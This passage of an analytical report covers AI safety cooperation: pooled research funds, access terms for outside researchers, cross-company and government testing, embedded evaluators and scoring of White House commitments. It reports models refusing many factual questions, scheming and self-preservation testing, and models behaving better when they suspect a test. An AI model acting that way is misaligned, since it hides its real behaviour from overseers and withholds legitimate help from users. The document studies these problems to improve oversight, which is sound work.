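The disagreement depends largely on how an adversary is most likely to learn of a weakness. If others will soon discover it anyway, a pause delays defenders with little benefit. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, which is some evidence for this. However, they did not say that they had found the same ones, and few other developers have models as capable as theirs. If theft is more likely, each new finding gives a spy something else to steal. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal such findings. Better security would reduce that risk while letting the research continue, so it seems the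 better first step. A short pause would be easier to justify if a company could not protect what it had already found.

### Five attempts to pool research

Warnings help with dangers that somebody has already noticed. To find new ones, or to develop better safeguards, companies can also pool research.

Five projects show different ways to share information and pool research. The Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings companies together with universities and civil society groups. The AI Safety Institute Consortium was an American government network. The AI Safety Fund gives grants on behalf of the Frontier Model Forum and its donors. AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an engineering consortium known for tests of computer speed. The Alignment Project is a research fund led by Britain's AI Security Institute.

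| Project and starting year | Who takes part | Money | Main products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI, 2016 | About 100 companies, universities, media organisations and civil society groups | Several million dollars a year | Guidance on AI-generated media and on releasing models; help in launching a database of AI incidents |
| AI Safety Fund, 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic donors | $12 million in total | 23 grants in two rounds, including tests for biological risks |
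| AI Safety Institute Consortium, 2024 | More than 200 organisations at launch | Members mainly contributed staff and expertise | Working groups on testing, risk management and labelling AI-generated content |
| AILuminate, 2024 | Companies and academics in an MLCommons working group | Part of a consortium that members support with dues | About 24,000 test prompts covering 12 types of hazard |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | British and Canadian public bodies, companies and charities | £15 million at launch; £27 million by February 2026 | About 60 research grants in the first round |

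The Partnership on AI has the longest record. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it, and Apple soon joined. In October 2020 the digital rights group Access Now resigned. Access Now wrote that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking, and that it had not seen membership change the companies' attitudes or lead them to consult civil society groups systematically. It had also come to support a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, which was difficult to pursue in an organisation that depended on consensus with technology companies.

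Access Now's departure doesn't settle whether the Partnership was useful, but as a member it could see whether companies changed, and it concluded that they had not. The Partnership's later guidance on AI-generated media, released in 2023, provides better evidence. Its first supporters included OpenAI, TikTok, Adobe and the BBC. Supporters agreed to publish accounts of how they applied the guidance, so outsiders can at least compare it with what companies say they did. Some of the credit belongs to others. Adobe, for example, had been working since 2019 on labels that show an image's origin.

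The AI Safety Institute Consortium's large membership made it useful for consultation but did little to protect its research agenda from a change of government. The Biden administration announced the consortium in February 2024, and the leading developers joined. In March 2025, under President Trump, Wired reported that a revised agreement for members had dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and included a request to work on reducing "ideological bias". In June the government renamed the parent institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre still works with developers and, according to VandeHei, was one of the two agencies that heard about the cryptographic weaknesses. But it is hard to find a case in which a developer changed a model because of the consortium's work.

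The AI Safety Fund produced the clearest example of adoption. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. With the fund's support, the non-profit SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many with photographs or microscope images. Expert virologists correctly answered about 22 per cent of questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent in 2025.

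Anthropic then included the test among the biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025 with stricter protections against weapons misuse. xAI, which is now part of SpaceXAI and was never a Forum member, adopted the test in its risk management framework. The money therefore produced a test that helped companies judge how dangerous their models were. This doesn't show that the test prevented an attack, or that Anthropic would have chosen weaker protections without it, since the company relied on several evaluations.

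Some results take longer to reach other researchers because they must first be reviewed for safety. Under a second grant, Nemesys Insights wrote roughly 1,000 prompts to test whether models could help with bacterial weapons. When the Forum published its annual report, the data was still awaiting a review of whether releasing it would be dangerous.

AILuminate tests more ordinary harms, such as help with violent crime, child sexual exploitation and encouragement of self-harm. MLCommons grades each model from "poor" to "excellent", largely by comparing its rate of unsafe answers with that of a set of reference models. It keeps about half the prompts secret so that developers cannot train a model to pass. In the first results, from December 2024, MLCommons rated no model excellent and rated one open research model poor.

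A shared scale like this could help a hospital or school choose between chatbots. If buyers used it, developers would have a reason to improve. There is little public evidence so far that many buyers use the grades this way, or that a developer has delayed a model because of its grade. The grades also become less informative as models take on longer tasks, because the original test consists of single questions. An agent can answer every question safely and still do something harmful on the twentieth step of a task.

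The Alignment Project is too new to judge by its results. It offers most recipients between £50,000 and £1 million, and some also receive computing power. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business supported it from the start, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million in 2026. In a few years, reviewers will be able to check whether developers use any of the methods the grants paid for. A finished paper would show that the researchers did their work, but the project would have done much more if a developer ran the method on a frontier model and changed the model's training because of the results.

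Pooling may also not have increased research overall, because a company that gives £5 million to a joint fund may cut its own grants by the same amount. Readers can't tell from the funds' annual totals whether this happened, but they could if the companies published their total spending on outside safety research before and after they joined.

### What researchers risk, and which terms protect them

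Outside researchers need access to models, data and computing power that only a few companies have. That dependence can affect what they study and publish, even if nobody asks them to change a conclusion.

Companies can end access at any time unless they have promised otherwise. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising, saying their data collection violated users' privacy. In August 2024 its parent company, Meta, shut down CrowdTangle, which journalists and academics had used for years to follow how posts spread. Meta offered a replacement, but fewer people could use it. AI researchers face a similar problem, because attempts to find dangerous behaviour can look like misuse. In March 2024 hundreds of them signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to suspend or sue people who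 test models in good faith.

A contract can reduce this risk by setting how long access lasts and requiring the company to give notice and reasons before ending it. The company should also keep the tested version of the model available until others have checked the results. Otherwise it can answer any criticism by saying the model has since changed. Researchers should be free to say publicly that a company withdrew their access.

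Control over publication is harder to handle because companies sometimes have good reasons to ask for cuts. A paper might expose personal data or describe a weakness that attackers could use immediately. The contract can list these reasons and limit the company's review to a fixed period, such as 30 days, but it should not let the company approve the conclusions. It can also set a date after which the researchers may describe a weakness even if the company has not fixed it. Many computer security researchers give companies 90 days.

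Good terms do not entirely remove the imbalance between a company and outside researchers. For a large study of the 2020 American election, outside academics worked with Meta on experiments involving Facebook and Instagram users. They took no money from Meta, published their research plans in advance and had the final say over their papers. Meta could object only on privacy or legal grounds. Michael Wagner, a professor and the project's independent rapporteur, judged the research rigorous but described its independence as "by permission". Meta's staff knew the data far better than the academics did, so the academics depended on them to learn what they could study with it.

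A laboratory that needs a grant renewed next year may avoid a project that could embarrass the donor. This is less likely if the donor commits money for several years and an independent body chooses the recipients. The Alignment Project partly meets these conditions, since a government institute runs it and no single company supplies most of the money.

The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, originally managed the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum took over when Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum lists a board made up of one representative from each of its six member companies, so a researcher who wants a grant to show that a member's safeguards fail must now apply to an organisation that the member helps to govern. The grants may still be just as good as before, but the Forum could reduce this conflict of interest by letting outside reviewers make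 the final choice and publishing their reasons.

None of these terms obliges a company to offer access or to renew it after an unwelcome result, but a law can. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, researchers approved by regulators can require very large online platforms to provide data for studying certain risks to society. A similar right of access to frontier models would need strict security, especially for work on weapons, but researchers would no longer depend on the goodwill of the companies they study.

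## Judging tests by rivals and outside evaluators

The companies that decide which researchers may study frontier models also produce most of the evidence about whether those models are safe. Tests by rivals, governments and outside evaluators can check that evidence, but their value depends on what the testers are allowed to see and report.

### What an outsider can add

In a risk report dated February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model met its threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that one of the 16 had never directly answered, which METR learned from Anthropic's private answers to its questions. Readers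 of the public report could not have found this small error, which METR expected Anthropic to correct.

An outsider with only public information can still think of tests that the company did not think of. But to check the company's own claims, an outsider usually needs information that the company has not published.

The choice of model matters because companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all. A test of a public chatbot reveals little about a stronger model that is already writing the company's code. Timing also matters because a company can still change the training if testers find a problem while it is under way, but a week before launch it has to choose between fixing the problem and launching on time.

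Testers need time and computing power as well as permission to access a model. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. A tester who makes 300 independent attempts has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no dangerous answers. With 3,000 attempts, the chance falls to 5 per cent. A short test may therefore find nothing wrong even if the model sometimes gives dangerous answers.

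An ordinary pre-release test can have quite restrictive terms. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave it ten business days of access through an API, the interface that lets outside software use a model. METR could read the model's reasoning, and Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR was not paid, and it drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR called the assessment preliminary and relied mainly on what Anthropic had told it.

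Judging a test also means asking who must act on a bad result. A tester may have the right to publish a failure but no power to delay the model's release. At a minimum, the company should name the person who receives the finding and let the tester retest the model after the fix.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards, such as filters, that would have interfered with the tests, but kept the safeguards they had trained into the models.

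OpenAI (2025) tested whether the Claude models put their developer's rules above a user's requests, resisted jailbreaks, and avoided both inventing facts and scheming, which means secretly working against the people in charge. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's own o3 all scored perfectly on one test of protecting a secret password. The Claude models generally resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, although in one scenario the gap with o3 disappeared once OpenAI allowed for its automatic grader's mistakes. On difficult factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but invented more facts. In the scheming tests, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best.

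Anthropic looked for other problems, including flattery, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini were, overall, at least as well aligned as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 sometimes behaved in concerning ways, especially when a user wanted help with something harmful.

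To their credit, both companies published results in which the other did better. But neither set of results reliably ranks the models. OpenAI warned that each company knew its own models better and had adjusted its tests very little for the other's. Some of the attacks were originally designed to defeat particular OpenAI models, so they may have missed different weaknesses in the Claude models. OpenAI also chose difficult situations and did not estimate how often the same behaviour would occur in ordinary use. Anthropic similarly warned that it looked for the worst things a model might try if it had the opportunity and did not measure how often such opportunities arise.

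There is little evidence that the exercise changed any model. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic had found several areas for improvement, but that these generally matched its existing research priorities. It pointed to improvements in GPT-5, which it had released three weeks before publishing the results, and partly credited them to its own new training method. Anthropic's findings may have encouraged that work, but OpenAI did not identify any change it made because of them, and Anthropic does not seem to have identified one from the exercise either.

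The companies do not appear to have published a second round by early December 2026. OpenAI had described the tests as fairly easy to run, so technical difficulty is unlikely to be the main reason. Rivalry may have contributed. At the start of August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said access for safety tests would continue. A schedule of future tests would be better evidence that companies regularly test one another, since a single successful exercise doesn't commit them to another.

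### Government testers

Government institutes have a better record of findings that led to fixes. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements letting the American institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their major new models before and after release. Both companies also worked voluntarily with Britain's AI Security Institute.

In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. Combined with a known type of attack, the flaws could have let an intruder take control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it repaired them within one business day. The British institute sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI changed its software, filters and enforcement of its rules in response.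 To help the institute do this work, OpenAI had given it models with some protections removed and unfinished versions of the safeguards.

Anthropic published a similar account that month. It had let both institutes test early versions of its safeguards, and one of their discoveries led it to redesign the safeguards to counter a whole class of attacks.

These accounts come mainly from the companies, which had reason to present the work as a success. But because they link particular findings to particular repairs, they are much better evidence than a promise to cooperate, and better than a general statement that testing has taken place. One such general statement appears in a company submission published as part of the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The developer describes work with the two institutes as "an additional layer of validation for key risks", which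 does not show whether the institutes found anything.

The main weakness of these agreements is that a company can decline to take part. In September 2026, Anthropic did not submit its latest model to the British institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Anthropic does not seem to have explained why. The decision raised fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier models.

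Without an explanation, it is hard to know how much to infer from the refusal. Anthropic might have worried about security, lacked time before the launch, or wanted to avoid trouble with Washington. METR had assessed Mythos 5.1 that month, and on the day of Semafor's report Anthropic promised an evaluator "wide-ranging access", so it was not avoiding all outside scrutiny. The refusal also concerned only one model and did not necessarily end the relationship. But a company that chooses its tester for each model can avoid the one it expects to be toughest, even if Anthropic had no such intention. It would help if companies published which institutes they had offered each model to and why they left any out.

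### Evaluators inside the companies

Three days after its September promise of embedded evaluators, Anthropic faced the question of whether METR could do the job. On 15 October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit that developed the virology test, and with the consultancy Accenture. It was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

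EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave the six-member METR team equipment and desks. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes the announcement as saying that METR's tools are roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams and that Anthropic encourages employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. Under the same terms, Anthropic cannot veto publication. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

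OpenAI took longer to give details. On 22 September it said outside groups would assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four evaluators: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a non-profit that studies model behaviour; and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models.

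| Evaluator | Main task | Terms | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with employee-like access | Began in October; first assessment published on 5 November |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Investigate whether models try to undermine human control | Six people for four months; limited contact with staff | Announced; two reports to come |
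| Transluce at OpenAI | Assess OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models and records | Due to start in early December |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in one very large training run, then test monitoring | Selected versions of the model and records from the run | Announced; second part only preliminarily agreed |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitor training and help to correct problems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Announced; some findings to be published later |

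The outside evaluators at OpenAI have useful access, but less than Altman promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff may examine a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends.

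Evaluators also have limited access to OpenAI's employees. Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Access to employees matters because they often know about problems that nobody has written down.

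OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they could ask to speak to people not on the approved list. A limited start is reasonable for a new arrangement that involves valuable secrets, but it does not fulfil a promise of employee-like access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes the same criticism, though he welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

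Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. It may benefit OpenAI and make the models safer, but helping a company improve its training is different from judging the company for the public. Anthropic's choice of Accenture also raises a question about independence, because the two companies have had a commercial partnership since 2025. Anthropic itself says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic in this way.

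### Who decides what the public learns

When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had the right to block publication of the entire review. Anthropic did not use this right, but METR wanted future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive information.

In February and March 2026, METR also examined the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and none had the right to approve the final public report. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out. A company that saw an unfavourable draft could therefore have avoided bad publicity by withdrawing before it approved the use of its private information. None of the four withdrew, but if one had, readers would not have known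 that the remaining companies were a selected group.

Anthropic's October terms removed the veto. But in November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this was confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence removed.

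If all of those removals fell within the agreed categories, the categories were broader than they sounded, at least for a study of how fast Anthropic's AI was improving. Anthropic's reason is still serious. A detailed account of how one company speeds up its research could help its rivals do the same, and a close view of a competitor's progress can itself make a race more dangerous. But the removals also prevent outside experts from checking METR's reasoning.

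Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers it especially harmful at present to keep evidence about risk private. An accountant can keep a client's documents private and still give a useful verdict, because accountants have agreed standards for what the verdict means. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and experts need to see and argue about the evidence before they can develop one. This is a good reason to publish as much as possible about test methods and results, even if computing budgets and training techniques stay secret.

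Even a heavily edited assessment can correct the public record. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace, while the private version said the overall speed-up could plausibly be more than twofold. The public wording sounded more certain than the company was, and people learned this because METR could read the private version and publish the difference.

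OpenAI's terms include some similar protections. Apollo may publish findings that OpenAI dislikes and explain how removals affect its conclusions. It cannot use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce controls the wording of its report but cannot publish any results about models that only OpenAI uses. The complete version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the public depends on that committee to act if Transluce finds a serious fault in an internal model.

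### How much assurance each test provides

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for comparing outside checks. The levels describe how confident people can be in an auditor's conclusions. A higher level does not mean that the model is safer, because an auditor could conclude with great confidence that a model is dangerous.

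At AAL-1, an auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called this the peak of current practice and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's word and looks at risks across the company, including how it protects its models from theft and who makes decisions about safety. Brundage and colleagues recommended this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

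AAL-3 and AAL-4 require auditors to assume still less and examine more. At the highest level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody can yet do this for a frontier developer, and the scale's designers want more research on how to make it possible.

Brundage and colleagues did not grade the tests of late 2026, but their descriptions allow a rough placement.

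| Case | Approximate level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's joint exercise | Below AAL-1 | Public models and almost no private information |
| Government tests before release | AAL-1 | Private access, but to particular models and safeguards |
| METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 | AAL-1 | Short test that relied mainly on Anthropic's information |
| METR's study of four companies | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 | Looked at each company's internal use of AI, but relied partly on what it was told |
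| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Up to AAL-2 on narrow questions | Deep access to selected material |
| METR inside Anthropic | Approaching AAL-2 | Broad access, but the first assessment covered only one type of risk |

The joint exercise ranks lowest because Brundage and colleagues define an audit as requiring deep access to private information. A simple test of a public model can still find a real fault without that access.

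The placements for OpenAI are provisional because its evaluators have published nothing from the programme yet. All the placements will also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues argue that each conclusion should state the conditions under which it holds, and should lapse when those conditions change. A company that trains a new model or changes its monitoring should not keep quoting an assessment made before the change.

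More than 40 people contributed to the proposal, including staff at METR, Apollo and Transluce, so some of its authors work for organisations that would benefit if companies commissioned more audits. But the proposal also calls for checks on auditors, including public disclosure of payments, waiting periods before they take jobs at companies they have audited, and an outside body to certify auditors.

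### Whether goodwill makes the tests worthless

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

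Amodei's comparison with banks shows that METR has less authority than a government supervisor. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor for writing an unwelcome report, but Anthropic could end METR's access, and METR could do little except tell the public.

METR's account supports part of the objection. It wrote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this influenced both the option to leave silently and how hard it resisted removals from the spring report. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and did not consider important to its conclusions. That may be ordinary caution, but a tester has more reason to be cautious when it needs companies to invite it back.

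METR can still tell the public something useful despite this objection. It takes donations and does not depend on fees from the companies it assesses, although it acknowledges that they have given it free access and computing credits. Over the year, it generally judged the risk of catastrophe from the models it examined to be low at the time, but it also found weaknesses in some of the safeguards and evidence that the companies relied on.

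A test can therefore be informative without giving the tester any control over the company. Better contracts would make it harder for a company to punish criticism. They could guarantee access for a fixed period, require the company to explain publicly why it ended access early, and have several evaluators report at different times. Evaluators still could not stop a release or return after the contract expires. Only a law could give them those powers, and in his November essay Amodei calls for one that would include embedded evaluators.

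### Whether models behave differently when they suspect a test

A model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested. This would be a problem even if the tester were completely independent and had unlimited time.

One test in the 2025 joint exercise shows how an artificial situation can affect a result. OpenAI told Sonnet 4 to answer wrong passwords with a fixed phrase. The model treated this as a possible trick or role-play, replied that it would not engage with manipulation, and never gave the phrase. OpenAI wanted to measure whether the model followed instructions, but the result partly reflected how suspicious the instructions looked.

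Joint research by Apollo and OpenAI provides stronger evidence. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. In a 2025 study, the two organisations trained o3 not to break rules secretly, and the rate at which it secretly broke them in tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model also became more likely to notice that it was being tested, and noticing made it behave better. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear outside tests.

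The error could be large. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of tasks it classifies as real and 1 per cent of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 80 per cent of an evaluator's tasks as tests, the evaluator will measure a rate of 2.8 per cent, less than a third of the rate in real use.

An evaluator who can read the model's reasoning may be able to separate the two groups and find the 10 per cent, which is one reason access to unedited reasoning is valuable. The method is imperfect, because a model may treat a task as a likely test without its reasoning showing this, and the tasks it treats as real may differ in other ways.

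Evaluators can also examine what a model did during ordinary work. Apollo plans to examine OpenAI's internal use of its models for attempts to undermine human control, and METR is due to search the records of a large training run. In ordinary work, a model sees fewer signs of being evaluated, although it may still have information that the company monitors it. But rare misbehaviour is harder to find in millions of routine tasks than in a test designed to provoke it, so evaluators need both kinds of evidence.

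Apollo will also investigate whether the reasoning behind an attempt to undermine control would be detectable. If not, a model's failure to mention being tested would be much weaker evidence that it had behaved naturally.

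## Scoring whether shared commitments are kept

An outsider may be able to check whether a company has kept a past promise by reading only the company's own publications, though the work is slow. This method works for almost any shared commitment, but the resulting score is easy to misread.

### Turning a promise into marks

If five AI companies promise to "work with independent experts to test powerful models before release", nobody can score the promise as worded, because a company that consulted one professor the day before a launch could say it had kept its word. A scorer has to split the promise into yes-or-no questions. Did people from outside the company test its most capable public model? Did they start before the release date? Did they test for every danger listed in the promise? These questions should stay close to the promise's wording, so that a company cannot fairly object that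 it never agreed to them.

Yes-or-no scoring loses a lot of detail, since a company that arranges one day of testing gets the same mark as one that arranges two months. But it lets people argue about one mark at a time, which is easier than arguing about whether a company is "responsible".

Before looking at any company, the scorers should decide what evidence counts and set a cutoff date for it. Otherwise they may be tempted to search harder for evidence that favors a company they already admire. Two scorers then mark every company separately and record the document and passage behind each mark. If they often disagree, the questions are probably too vague. After settling their disagreements, they publish every mark with its evidence so that companies can correct mistakes and readers can recalculate the totals.

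### Sixteen companies and their promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, is the first comprehensive check of whether companies kept their 2023 commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September, and Apple in July 2024.

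The 16 companies made eight commitments. They promised to attack their own models to find faults (red-teaming), share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported faults, help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models could and could not do. The last two commitments were to study risks to society and to apply AI to society's greatest challenges. The White House set out the commitments in three pages and created no way to monitor whether companies kept them.

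Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. They scored 16 companies on each indicator, for a total of 480 scores. They counted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analyses. They collected the main documents by hand, then used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed and read the pages it found. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model.

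Two of the four researchers scored all 480 cases separately and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6 per cent. Two people who each awarded marks at random to about half the cases would agree roughly 50 per cent of the time, so the researchers' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. All four researchers then discussed the 117 disputed marks and settled each one. There were about seven disputed marks per company, so a gap of one or two marks between companies means very little.

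A company's total is the share of the 30 indicators it met. Public reporting has seven indicators and rewards for reporting faults have two, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much. Weighting the eight commitments equally would change the ranking slightly. Microsoft would lead Google by 74 per cent to 72, whereas Google leads by 77 to 73 on the simple count.

OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and the average was 52 per cent, according to the study's published summary. Apple came last with 13 per cent. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 got nothing. (The average is 23 per cent if Palantir gets full marks by default for not building frontier models, as it does in the detailed tables.)

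The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so the extra two months probably explain little. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better, and the scores support this. Six of the first seven signers belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, and they had the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, below the later group's average. The type of company therefore seems to matter more than how early it signed.

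### How Anthropic got 24 marks out of 30

Anthropic came second with 80 per cent. The full version of the study explains each mark Anthropic received, giving detail that the overall score leaves out.

| Commitment | Marks | What decided them |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | Staff and outside experts tested its models for the listed risks |
| Information sharing | 4 of 4 | Membership of industry and government bodies; early access to models for the US AI Safety Institute |
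| Security of model weights | 2 of 3 | Published security measures, but no clear statement that only staff who need the weights can reach them |
| Rewards for reporting faults | 2 of 2 | An invitation-only programme that covered model safety and jailbreaks |
| Labelling AI-generated sound and images | 4 of 4 | Default marks, because Anthropic made no models that produce them |
| Public reporting | 7 of 7 | Documents for Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 |
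| Research on risks to society | 2 of 4 | Safety research and child protection counted; no evidence on privacy or on the power of its trust and safety team |
| Society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | Courses on using Claude and a public consultation did not meet the criteria |

Anthropic received four of its 24 marks for keeping a promise that did not apply to it. Without those four indicators, it scores 20 out of 26, or 77 per cent. It received three more marks for joining the Frontier Model Forum and the government's AI Safety Institute Consortium. The Forum's members did not sign their information-sharing agreement until March 2025, three months after the study's cut-off, so these marks are better evidence that Anthropic had joined the right organisations than that it regularly warned its rivals.

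The same caution applies to the lost marks. Anthropic missed one security mark because its policy discussed tools for controlling access without specifically mentioning the model weights. One more sentence in the policy might have earned the mark without any change to the company's security.

### What a high score leaves open

Some companies may keep promises without telling anyone, especially on security, where describing the defences in detail could help a thief. A zero in the study can therefore mean that a company did nothing, or that it did a great deal and didn't disclose it.

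Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. They still required public evidence because the companies had made widely publicized promises and said they supported transparency. Relying on each company's own publications was also fair in one respect, since any company could raise its score by publishing more. For each security indicator, at least one company had published evidence of meeting it, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more without much risk.

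This is a good argument for most of the commitments, because one of their stated purposes was to earn public trust, and people can't trust a precaution they have never heard of. It is less convincing when the aim is to find out what companies did. For that, a scorer could use three answers instead of two: evidence that the company kept the promise, evidence that it broke it, and no evidence either way.

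A high score also does not show that the promise changed what a company did. The study's search went back to the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed. OpenAI earned marks for a programme that pays people who report faults, but it had launched the programme in April 2023, three months before it promised the White House that it would have one. The study recommends that, six months after making a commitment, companies report what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. Anthropic already keeps a public page that matches its commitments to its actions, though such a page does not establish what the company would have done without the commitments.

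Companies can also keep a commitment poorly. A year after the first signatures, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, as saying that companies were technically meeting most of the commitments but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid for reports of faults but excluded jailbreaks. Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models, whereas Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI a mark for including them. The programme may have changed in between, or the wording may have been vague enough to allow both readings.

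Rushed testing is just as hard to detect from a yes-or-no score, because a company that rushes its tests can still truthfully say that it tests its models. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI squeezed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week, and that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe.

Finally, none of the 30 indicators measures harm, so even a perfect score would not show a safety outcome.

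### The promise to publish a safety framework

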